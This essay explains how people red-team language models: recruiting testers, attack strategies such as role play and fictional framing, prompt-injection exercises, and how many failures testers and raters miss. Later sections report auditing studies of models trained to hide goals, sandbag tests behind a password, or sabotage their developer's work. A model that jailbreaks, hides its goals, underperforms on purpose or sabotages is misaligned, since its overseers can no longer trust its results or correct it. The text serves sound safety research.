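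The interface also limits who can test. A programming interface lets testers run many prompts automatically, but far more people can use a chat window, which also resembles what customers will use. If a company recruits patients as testers and gives them a programming interface, only those who can program will be able to take part.

Anthropic used open applications to find testers for a system that guards its models against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that applicants described their jailbreaking experience and answered open-ended questions. An AI model, Claude 3 Opus, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the highest scorers. It invited 405 people, mostly through an announcement on its website. This method can find talented people whom nobody at the company knows, but it favours people who write good applications.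 An organiser could compare the grades with what each tester later found, but the comparison would leave out rejected applicants, who might have done just as well.

People outside an AI company often cannot assess its choice of testers. Ahmad and colleagues list testers' backgrounds among the details a developer might publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's mention of a "strong network" of testers with "deep subject matter expertise". The reviewers gave that developer 10 per cent for open-ended red teaming by third parties and asked it to set out the external team's methods and expertise.

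### An uneven crowd in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) provides some early evidence on how much the choice of tester matters. It describes an Anthropic red-teaming exercise in unusual detail. The company recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 of them mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Between November 2021 and June 2022, they made 38,961 attacks on models far weaker than today's.

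About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Since these figures measure only volume, Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each worker was, using an automated score for the most harmful reply in each conversation. They found that some workers were particularly good at drawing out harmful replies. Allowing for these differences did not change their main conclusions about the models.

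The automated score has a weakness as a measure of talent because it came from a model that Anthropic trained on the workers' own choices about which of two replies was more harmful. The busiest workers probably made most of those choices, so testers who shared their idea of harm would look more effective. The exercise is good evidence that testers differed, but weaker evidence about which of them were best.

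Pay probably encouraged some workers to keep trying the same easy kind of harm. Anthropic paid workers on Mechanical Turk between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, however long these took. One time-saving template asked for an insulting term for a particular group that started with a particular letter, so a worker could reuse it by changing the group or the letter. This produces many attacks, but researchers learn very little from them.

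The crowd workers also missed some kinds of attack. The models had learned partly from Python code, but the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. Anthropic staff found in informal tests that a model would produce offensive replies if asked to play a malevolent character, an attack they describe as missing from the released data. Some workers asked how to make bombs or methamphetamine, but Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers understood enough chemistry to judge the answers. The researchers also could not tell whether a worker's background affected success, because the 115 people who completed the demographic survey did so anonymously.

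### When to trust an expert's intuition

Skilled testers and experienced professionals often judge quickly and can't fully explain their judgements. Kahneman and Klein asked when other people should trust such judgements in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew how each would do, but the training school's results showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Klein had studied fire commanders who chose a good course of action without comparing it with any other.

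They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation reminds a person of similar ones. The situation must therefore contain valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does, because the infection has early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. A stock trader lacks such cues because the share price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus that this kind of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

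Kahneman and Klein add that feedback can be quick and still mislead. They cite an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. They also cite research that found nurses, physicians and auditors skilled at some parts of their jobs and poor at others, and that listed psychiatrists among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly. Confidence is little help in telling skilled judgements from poor ones, because people can feel equally sure of both.

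Kahneman and Klein's conditions can be applied to each part of a tester's work, though neither man was writing about AI. The search for failures usually offers valid cues, because a given model responds to some kinds of request more readily than others, even if no request succeeds every time. Kahneman and Klein accept such uncertainty and count poker as a high-validity game, since good players improve their odds without winning every hand. But developers keep changing their models. Once a company has trained its chatbot to resist role play, a tester's feel for role play may be of little use.

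The chatbot answers within seconds, so testers get quick feedback on an attack. A tester who wants a secret password knows at once whether she has it, but one who wants an overconfident answer has to decide for herself whether she got one. Anthropic's testers rated their own success, and when three reviewers later rated 1,000 of the attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original testers was low, at 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees. Much like the physician who kept confirming his hunches, a tester who overrates her favourite trick will keep using it and keep recording successes.

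Judging real harm meets the conditions least well. A nurse in a clinic learns from the X-ray whether she was right about an ankle. When she rates a chatbot's answer, she gets no such feedback and cannot examine the patient. Her experience still helps because many of the cues are the same, but she can't tell from her confidence where her skill runs out. A chemist judging whether an answer would help an amateur make a weapon is in a worse position, because hardly anyone has watched enough such attempts to learn what makes them succeed. He can still use his explicit knowledge to show that a step is wrong, but his hunch about what the amateur could manage deserves much less trust.

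Testers chosen for lived experience don't need feedback to report their own reactions correctly. If a woman says that a joke about women offends her, the organiser wants to record that reaction. But if she says that most women would take offence, she is making a prediction, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to her as they do to anyone else.

An organiser can improve the feedback, even if it can't make the model more stable. For example, the health company could have nurses return their verdicts to the testers the same day. It could also mix in conversations that several clinicians had already discussed and agreed on, so that testers and raters could find their own errors.

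### STAR: matching people to the harm

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, treated lived experience as a form of expertise and tested its value as part of a large exercise. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed proprietary chatbot, and 286 people rated the conversations. Many did both jobs, though never on the same conversation, so 313 people took part in all. The researchers paid them for their time, at or above the local living wage, so that nobody could earn more by rushing.

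For each conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five settings: the rule the tester should get the chatbot to break, how aggressively to try, the kind of use to imitate (such as entertainment or looking up facts), a topic that the tester usually chose, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. For example, a tester might have to pose as someone looking for facts and use any trick she could think of to draw out a stereotype about Black women. The groups came from four labels for race and three for gender, alone or in some combinations. Because the program varied the settings at random, the researchers could spread attacks across all the areas they cared about and later analyse the effect of each setting.

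In half of the attacks on a group, the tester belonged to that group. Raters normally belonged to the targeted group, while medical professionals rated conversations on medicine and fact-checkers rated those on public affairs. For comparison, the researchers also collected ratings from people outside the targeted group.

Two raters marked each conversation on a four-point scale, from definitely breaking the rule to definitely not breaking it, and explained their reasons. If their marks differed by two or more points, a third person with the same kind of background read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own mark and reasons. The researchers kept all three marks rather than letting the third replace the first two.

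| What Weidinger and colleagues compared | Members of the targeted group | Others | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who judged that the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who judged that it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Testers' success at breaking the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Testers' success at breaking any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

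In Weidinger and colleagues' study, lived experience made more difference to judging hate speech than to provoking it. Members of the targeted group flagged hate speech more often than other raters, but the difference for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. Testers had no clear advantage when they tried to provoke attacks on their own group. The researchers had expected that they might, since people tend to know the slurs and tropes used against them.

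For both kinds of harm together, the paper's text gives flagging rates of 45 per cent for members of the group and 30 per cent for outsiders. Its tables give 38 or 39 per cent for outsiders, which narrows the gap from fifteen points to six or seven. Even 39 per cent is odd, because outsiders flagged 41 per cent for each rule separately, and a pooled rate can't be lower than both of its parts unless the rows cover different sets of conversations.

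The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 17 per cent of the conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so the two rates come largely from different conversations. The researchers also told matched raters that, based on their survey answers, they were "best suited" to judge from their group's perspective. If outsiders did not get a similar message, some of the difference may come from the message.

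Testers who flag more conversations aren't necessarily more accurate, since there is no independent answer to check their judgements against. Weidinger and colleagues partly avoid this problem by arguing that the people a harm affects have a better claim to define it. Their argument is about authority, so it could be right even if both groups had flagged the same conversations.

The raters' explanations are in some ways more informative than the rates. Members of a targeted group more often objected to indirect allusions and to "positive" stereotypes. Raters outside the group were stricter in some conversations, because they more often objected when the chatbot did not comment on a user's prejudiced remark, but they were also more willing to accept a disclaimer as sufficient.

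Arbitrators usually weighed both explanations rather than simply choosing a side. The researchers learned from the explanations that some raters disagreed only because they had read the rules differently. For example, they differed on whether a story that depicts discrimination "promotes" it, and whether the chatbot is at fault when a tester has tricked it. An organiser can resolve at least some of these disputes by rewriting the rule. Overall agreement was 0.50 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers didn't test the exercise without arbitration, so it is unclear whether an arbitrated mark is better than the average of two marks.

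In the structured settings, a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender predicted the chatbot's failures better than one that treated the two separately (*p* = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). Separate tests for race and gender could have missed this pattern. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although their exploratory tests found higher rates for only some groups of non-white women.

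They also sorted samples of conversations into twenty clusters by topic, drawing on their own STAR exercise, Anthropic's crowd, the 2023 DEF CON competition, and real users who had flagged a chatbot's replies as bad. About 56 per cent of the STAR conversations fell into three clusters, on gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, so testers mostly kept to the topics they were instructed to cover. The largest cluster of user complaints, on advice and recommendations, contained 30 per cent of the complaints but only 1.3 per cent of the STAR conversations, and even smaller shares of those from the other two exercises. The comparison is imperfect, because users may flag what annoys them rather than what harms them, and the conversations involved different models.

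### A wide range of people or a few specialists

One argument for recruiting a broad range of testers is that they can cover more possible harms. People with different lives ask different questions, and a company can't write instructions for a harm that none of its staff has imagined. Ahmad and colleagues add that outside testers can supply knowledge of regional politics and culture, and that their independence makes the results easier to trust.

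Broad testing takes a lot of money and time, however. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers in 2022, and Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times that. The STAR exercise took 3,236 hours of participants' time, about half of it spent on rating. Costs also rise quickly with the number of groups and topics. If the health company wants 100 conversations for every combination of eight patient groups and ten medical topics, it needs 8,000 in total.

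Specialists can settle questions that a crowd can't, such as whether a dose is lethal, and a few of them may be enough. They can also write the first test examples for a field that has none, which one practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* thought required human experts. But specialists who trained in the same way may share blind spots. They also need room to use what they know, and Weidinger and colleagues concede that instructions as structured as theirs could hinder experts. Their exercise had a sensible reason to use medical professionals for medical conversations, but it did not measure the benefit by comparing them with lay raters.

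Broad recruitment can also turn into tokenism, where one or two people have to speak for everyone who shares a label. Of the 313 STAR participants, about six (1.9 per cent) described themselves as non-binary and about 23 (7.3 per cent) as Asian. The researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted. Someone whose parents came from Korea may have met different stereotypes from someone whose parents came from Pakistan, yet both would count as a match for an attack on Asian people. Zhang and colleagues share Gillespie and colleagues' worry that this burden falls unfairly on workers from minorities.

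Demographic categories stand in for knowledge that an organiser can sometimes ask about directly. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) had applicants describe their own experience of the stereotype under test. The health company could ask people whether they had ever delayed treatment because of reassuring advice, and their answers would be more informative than their age or sex. It should still record age and sex, because otherwise it couldn't notice that nobody over 70 had taken part.

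The company can divide the work among different groups. Patients who differ in age, health and distance from a clinic could write the opening questions, leaving out whatever they normally would. A skilled tester could then continue those conversations to find where the chatbot stops being cautious. Nurses could judge whether the facts support everything in each answer, while patients say what they would have done after reading it. If the nurses rate an answer suitably cautious but most of the patients say they would have stayed at home with a broken ankle, the company has found a failure that the nurses' ratings alone would have missed.

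## How people search for failures and how many they miss

Each patient and nurse the health company recruits has to decide what to type to the model. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of them out of curiosity and in their own time. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. The interviewees' jobs ranged from senior scientist to inventory work at a cannabis farm. The researchers asked them to share their screens and attack a model during the call.

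### Guess, try, read, revise

A tester guesses what kind of request might make the model fail, tries it, reads the reply, revises the guess and tries again. Suppose a patient tells the health chatbot that her knee has been stiff every morning since the spring, and it lists three possible causes. She wonders whether the detail made it cautious, so she types only that her knee is stiff and gets a single confident diagnosis. Now she wants to know whether the same thing happens with a stiff neck, which she hadn't planned to ask about. Inie and colleagues use Donald Schön's term "reflection-in-action" for forming a strategy while carrying it out in this way, which one interviewee called "a trance state of trial and error".

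The researchers sorted what people tried into 12 strategies under five headings. Testers changed the language or style of a request, used rhetoric as they would on a person, described a world with different rules, or presented the request as fiction. The fifth heading, stratagems, covers tricks that often rely on knowing how a model produces text. Specific techniques became outdated faster than the strategies behind them.

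Testers also borrowed ideas from each other. One interviewee thought the whole scene was perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who kept playing with the same ideas. Sharing probably makes each tester more productive, but a dozen people who share ideas will try a narrower range of them than a dozen who work alone.

Two later exercises give an idea of the pace. The 20 people whom Kim and colleagues recruited to test for stereotypes made 82 attempts in sessions of 45 minutes, or about four each. Kim and colleagues report that an attempt took 6.7 turns of conversation on average, but some took one turn and the longest took 26. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven hired experts spent 144 hours on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read. They submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 worked against at least one model. That comes to a submission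 every three minutes and a success every 22 minutes, at about $52 per success. It doesn't follow that they found 386 weaknesses, because many of the successes may be variations on one idea. (Software can guess faster still. An automated attacker beat human testers on one dataset in *GPT-Red* (2026), though its developers caution that this doesn't make it better in general.)

### Getting stuck and stopping

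Fixation is the tendency to keep working on the idea one already has. One interviewee compared the search to crossing a landscape and described getting stuck in "local maxima", hilltops that are higher than everything nearby but lower than a hill elsewhere. A tester whose request partly works will keep rewording it, which doesn't lead to a completely different request. Another interviewee would get "trapped for an hour or two" on something he had never meant to try. The conversation makes fixation worse because a model's replies build on what came before. One tester complained that once a model had put werewolves into a story, the only way to get rid of them was to undo the conversation back to before they appeared.

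The search also has no natural end. Inie and colleagues compare many attacks to "wicked problems", planning problems with no clear stopping rule, and say that attackers stop when the output is "good enough". Most interviewees who weren't professional red teamers estimated spending between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

Stopping at "good enough" suits a hobbyist who wants one striking screenshot, but it suits the health company much less. A patient who has received a confident misdiagnosis of her knee may feel that she has done her job, and nobody learns how the chatbot answers questions about chest pain. Stopping without finding a failure also proves little. One interviewee couldn't think of a time when his team had failed to make a model misbehave, though he was talking about the models of early 2023.

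Good records would help by showing which areas nobody has tried. Most interviewees had no structured way of keeping their prompts or the model's replies, and many thought they should have one. One of the more systematic interviewees drew up a grid with kinds of attack along one side and attributes such as race or age along the other, then looked at each combination. Empty cells in such a grid are hard to overlook, so it guards fairly well against fixation, but it only covers attacks and attributes that somebody thought of.

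These interviews cover how people searched at one point in time, and most of those people had become known by posting their successes. We can't tell from them how common each habit is among testers hired by companies.

### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

Deadlines and prizes also affect how people search for failures, and the public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023 had both. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it as the first public event of its kind. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran it, and 2,244 people took part, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, counts over 17,000 conversations in two and a half days.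 Its writers included people from Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models, but the writers state that they did the analysis independently.

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* describes a contest that gave people 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes per task, and awarded winners an expensive graphics card. Anyone who wanted to complete as many tasks as possible had good reason to drop a difficult one quickly. Contestants averaged fewer than eight conversations each, so unless one conversation often served for several tasks, the typical contestant did not attempt most of them.

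An exercise like this is good at finding failures that appear within a few messages but much worse at finding those that take 26 turns. The number of failures recorded for a task also depends on how many people thought the task was worth their time, so a low count doesn't show that the models were good at it.

The organisers changed the incentive for a follow-up contest. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the new goal was to discover major flaws in a language model, beyond one-off failures, and there was a grand prize for the best single submission. This gives contestants a reason to spend the whole session on one flaw and check that it is a real pattern. The health company could pay testers by the hour, as the STAR researchers did, and add a bonus for any kind of failure that nobody else has reported. The bonus would reward variety, which Anthropic's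 crowdworkers in 2022 had little reason to provide.

### Two evaluators, two lists

Even testers with the same brief and the same pay report different failures. Usability researchers, who study how easily people can use a product, have long known this and call it the evaluator effect.

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse videotapes of the same four test sessions. Together they detected 93 problems. All four detected only 20 per cent of these, and 46 per cent appeared on just one evaluator's list. Since they all watched the same tapes, the lists differed because of what each evaluator noticed and considered a problem.

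Experience doesn't remove the effect. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) repeated the exercise with experienced professionals, nine of whom analysed moderated sessions. On average, each of the nine reported a third of the problems that the group reported in total. The true share is even lower if all nine missed some problems.

Hertzum and Jacobsen had already reviewed eleven such studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003, first published in 2001). Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 per cent, depending on the study. Novices and experts both disagreed, about trivial and severe problems and in simple and complex systems. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute this to vague goals, which lead evaluators to try different tasks; vague procedures, which leave them anchored to their first impressions; and vague criteria, which allow almost anything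 to count as a problem. They recommend using several evaluators, since no method eliminates the disagreement completely.

Evaluators' findings probably diverge more in red teaming. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues note in *Is What You See What You Get?* that findings diverge more when there are fewer controls between evaluators, and a tester who may type anything into a chatbot works under very few.

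Low overlap between testers' reports may mean that the system has many real faults and each person finds a few of them, in which case the company should hire more testers. It could also mean that people are reporting things that aren't faults, and then more testers will mostly add false reports. Overlap alone can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has a complete list of the real faults.

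### Estimating what remains

If the reported faults are real, a formula can estimate how many people it takes to find most of them. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, start with the chance that one evaluator finds a given problem, which they call λ (lambda). The chance that the evaluator misses it is 1 − λ. If *n* evaluators work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − λ)^*n*, and with *N* problems in total:

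found = *N*(1 − (1 − λ)^*n*)

Across the studies analysed, the probability λ that a single evaluator finds a given problem averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. At 0.31, five evaluators all miss a given problem with probability 0.69^5, or about 0.16, so together they find about 84 per cent of problems.

The formula gives every problem the same λ. Suppose instead that half the problems are obvious (λ = 0.55) and half are obscure (λ = 0.07). The average is still 0.31, but five evaluators find 98 per cent of the obvious half and only 30 per cent of the obscure half, or 64 per cent overall.

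| Evaluators | Found if every λ is 0.31 | Found if half are 0.55 and half 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 47% |
| 5 | 84% | 64% |
| 10 | 98% | 76% |
| 15 | over 99% | 83% |

It takes 16 evaluators to find the share that the simple formula promises from five.

Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others. They argued that a single λ would still work because they treated discoveries as a Poisson process, a standard model of independent random events, and independent Poisson processes add up to another one. That holds for the total number of sightings, but the formula predicts the number of distinct problems found, which doesn't increase when an obvious problem is seen for the tenth time.

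In one study from Nielsen and Landauer's own data, 15 people tried out an office software package, and the evaluators recorded 145 problems, 76 of which came up with only one person. The values they fitted to this study (*N* = 166, λ = 0.12) imply about 50 such one-off problems. We would expect this surplus if many problems were hard to see, and it suggests that more than the predicted 21 were still undiscovered.

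This matters most when a team uses the formula to decide when to stop, which Nielsen and Landauer recommend. After two evaluators, they divide the number of faults a pair finds by the number one person finds, and subtract the result from 2 to estimate λ. They then divide the number one person finds by λ to estimate *N*. Suppose the health chatbot has 100 faults, half obvious and half obscure as above. One tester finds 31 on average and a pair finds 46.6, so the estimates are λ = 0.5 and *N* = 62. Five testers will find 64, so the company would conclude that it had found everything when 36 faults remained. Refitting the curve to all five testers' results raises the estimate of *N* only to about 67.

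Chatbots also make the formula harder to apply in other ways. An interface has a limited number of screens, but a chatbot accepts any sentence, and *N* depends on how people group its failures. Overconfidence about knees and overconfidence about necks could count as one failure or two. Because a chatbot's answers vary, a tester can also enter a prompt that sometimes triggers a failure and not see it. Testers who share techniques aren't independent, so ten of them may find only as many failures as four or five independent testers would. Usability subjects work through set tasks, but testers usually choose their own, so λ will change with the instructions and the prize.

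Nobody appears to have tested the formula on open-ended AI systems. A test would need people working separately on a model that doesn't change, and an agreed rule for deciding when two reports describe the same fault. Until someone runs one, the health company should assume that its testers have found a smaller share of the faults than the formula estimates, because some faults are easier to see than others and testers share tricks.

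### Planting faults to count the misses

A more direct way to find out how much people miss is to hide something and see whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), one team trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, and teams of researchers who didn't know the goal tried to uncover it. Because the first team knows the goal, it can score the other teams' conclusions against it.

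Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists the drawbacks of such a game. People can't play it twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Auditors vary in skill, and it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. Anthropic therefore gave the same game to an AI agent, which found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of its attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as people do. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. By the discovery formula, five independent attempts at 13 per cent should include the right answer half the time. The shortfall may be because the agents tended to go wrong in the same way, or because the pooling step discarded some correct answers.

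*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors look for sandbagging, which means that a model conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, formed a team of three or four builders and another of three or four auditors. The builders prepared five models. Two of them did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the builders prove that the models had the ability. The other three were benign, so that auditors could not succeed simply by suspecting every model, but the builders could give them odd habits to mislead the auditors.

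In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, question the models and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. This training revealed the sandbagger they had missed, raising their score to two out of five. They would have scored the same by calling every model a sandbagger, and three out of five by calling every model benign.

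The false alarms matter as much as the miss. When an auditor expects to find something wrong, any odd reply starts to look like evidence, and the builders had supplied plenty of them. But Taylor and colleagues point out that one team of auditors is far too few to estimate how often auditors fail in general. The builders also trained their models specifically to fool the auditors, so these models may have been harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident.

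Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign ones for comparison. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. One researcher then had two hours to read what he chose and give a verdict, and he judged all five models correctly. The agent's scores and summaries had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but the average scores didn't reveal them because the benign models also behaved erratically. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

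One person with an automated agent scored five out of five in two hours, whereas a team had scored one out of five in 160 person-hours. The most likely reason is that these saboteurs had not been trained to hide. Some of them stated their intentions in their private reasoning, which the auditor could read. The auditor was also one of the paper's authors and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so he was exceptionally well prepared. The result is good evidence that this kind of audit catches blatant sabotage, but we can infer little from it about careful sabotage.

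Both games had too few models and auditors to show how much harder some faults are to find than others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, come closer by using AI investigators, which can repeat an audit as many times as needed. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and ran an investigator 16 times on each model. The investigator could make ten guesses at the end of each run. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool.

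Results varied widely around this average, depending on the planted behaviour. With chat access, the investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries of conversations from a separate auditing program, it did slightly worse overall. It identified deference more often, in 41 of 64 runs, but the animal welfare behaviour less often, in 37 of 64.

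Adding a second method can therefore help more than repeating the first. If runs are independent, two runs with chat access have a 46 per cent chance of finding the deference at least once, while one run with each method has a 74 per cent chance. AI systems did these runs, and people may not differ in the same way, but the same arithmetic applies to any people who miss different things, which supports pairing a nurse with a patient rather than with another nurse.

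The health company could plant faults of its own. It could train one copy of the chatbot to be overconfident about ankles and another to be overconfident about chest pain, and mix them with normal copies to catch false alarms. If eight of ten testers find the ankle fault and only one finds the chest pain fault, the company has a rough estimate of λ for each. Ten testers would all miss a real fault with a λ of 0.1 about a third of the time.

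## How a person judges one output

When a tester draws out a dangerously confident answer about chest pain, the health company learns from it only if the person reading the transcript recognises the failure. Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight since he carried boxes upstairs, and the chatbot replies that he has strained a muscle and should rest. The nurse rating this answer has to read it closely enough to notice that it names only one cause and does not mention a possible heart problem. She then compares it with the rubric, under which an answer fails if it claims more than a clinician could know from the user's message. This answer does, but so do many useful answers to some degree, so she also has to decide how much overclaiming is too much.

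Two nurses can differ at any of these steps, starting with the reading, because some failures take much more work to notice than others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check model outputs for ten kinds of error. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.94 on whether the model had refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it had stated something false. Raters can spot a refusal just by reading the output, but they often have to look up a claim to know that it is false.

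### Telling harm apart and being willing to flag it

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception, separately measures how well a person can distinguish two kinds of thing and how readily she reports one of them. Applying it to a rater of AI outputs requires a set of outputs whose correct labels are already known. The rater's hit rate is the share of harmful outputs she flags, and her false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs she flags.

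In the theory, every output gives the rater some strength of evidence that it is harmful. These strengths form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for acceptable outputs and one, further along, for harmful ones. She flags everything beyond her threshold. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Two numbers then describe the rater:

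d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the curves, and it is 0 for someone who can't tell harmful outputs from acceptable ones. The criterion, c, is the position of a judge's threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to flag outputs as harmful.

A nurse who flags 80 per cent of harmful answers and 10 per cent of acceptable ones has a d′ of about 2.12 and a c of about 0.22, since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The d′ means she is fairly good at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones, and the positive c means she leans slightly towards passing answers.

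Suppose a nurse reviews 10,000 answers, of which 1 per cent are harmful. She catches 80 of the 100 harmful answers but also flags 990 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so only 80 of her 1,070 flags, or about 7.5 per cent, are correct. If half the answers had been harmful and her error rates had stayed the same, about 89 per cent of her flags would have been correct.

She could change this by moving her threshold, without getting any better at telling the answers apart.

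| Threshold (d′ is 2.12 throughout) | c | Hits | False alarms | Flags that are correct if 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | −0.54 | 95% | 30% | 3% |
| As above | 0.22 | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Flags reluctantly | 1.26 | 42% | 1% | 30% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. The company may well accept thousands of false alarms to miss very little if a doctor will check every flag before anything happens, but probably not if a flag automatically blocks an answer.

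A company can push its raters towards the wrong threshold by scoring them on the share of labels they get right. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is the natural logarithm of the ratio of acceptable to harmful outputs, divided by d′. Here that is ln(99)/2.12, or about 2.16. A nurse with this threshold would flag only 14 of the 100 harmful answers and about 6 acceptable ones. She would make 93 errors, against 1,010 for the nurse who caught 80, so a manager looking at accuracy would prefer her even though she misses 86 harmful answers. If the company instead thinks a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a needless flag, the best c is 0, which gives a hit rate of 86 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent.

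The 30 flags among 400 answers in the company's first trial are also harder to interpret than they looked, because a nurse with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent would flag about 40 answers even if none were overconfident. The company therefore has to check its nurses against trusted labels, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend for any judge. Only other clinicians can provide those labels for overconfidence.

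### When harmful outputs are rare

Real people, unlike the nurse so far, change their threshold depending on how many harmful answers they meet. Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, in which someone looks for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the proportion of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same low-prevalence effect.

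*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a condition in which 1 to 30 per cent of displays contained a target and one in which 40 to 60 per cent did. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ detectably from novices.

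The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data. Still, the direction is very consistent across tasks.

Some of what looks like a strict threshold may be inattention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If the nurse from the table stops reading half of her answers and simply passes them, her hit rate halves to 40 per cent and her false alarm rate to 5 per cent. Her c rises from 0.22 to 0.95, although her idea of what counts as overconfident hasn't changed at all. Her d′ also falls, to 1.39,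 and Caruso and colleagues found no consistent fall of that kind, so inattention is unlikely to explain the whole effect. (Mind wandering isn't the same as fatigue either, though a tired rater might well be prone to it.)

How people respond when a category becomes rare also depends on feedback. In classification tasks without feedback, people tend to widen the category to include milder cases. Caruso and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, and it is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. When people learn after each item whether they were right, they become more reluctant to report the rare category, presumably because they are repeatedly told they were right to pass items. In several more realistic search tasks, withholding feedback removed this reluctance but did not reliably reverse it.

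These findings lead to opposite predictions for the health company. Its nurses classify answers and usually get no feedback, so as the chatbot improves, they may start flagging answers they would once have passed. The measured failure rate would then understate the improvement. If a supervisor confirms each mark immediately, the nurses may instead start to miss failures. I am not very confident in either prediction, because a T hidden among Ls is either there or not, whereas overconfidence comes in degrees and takes a minute of reading to judge.

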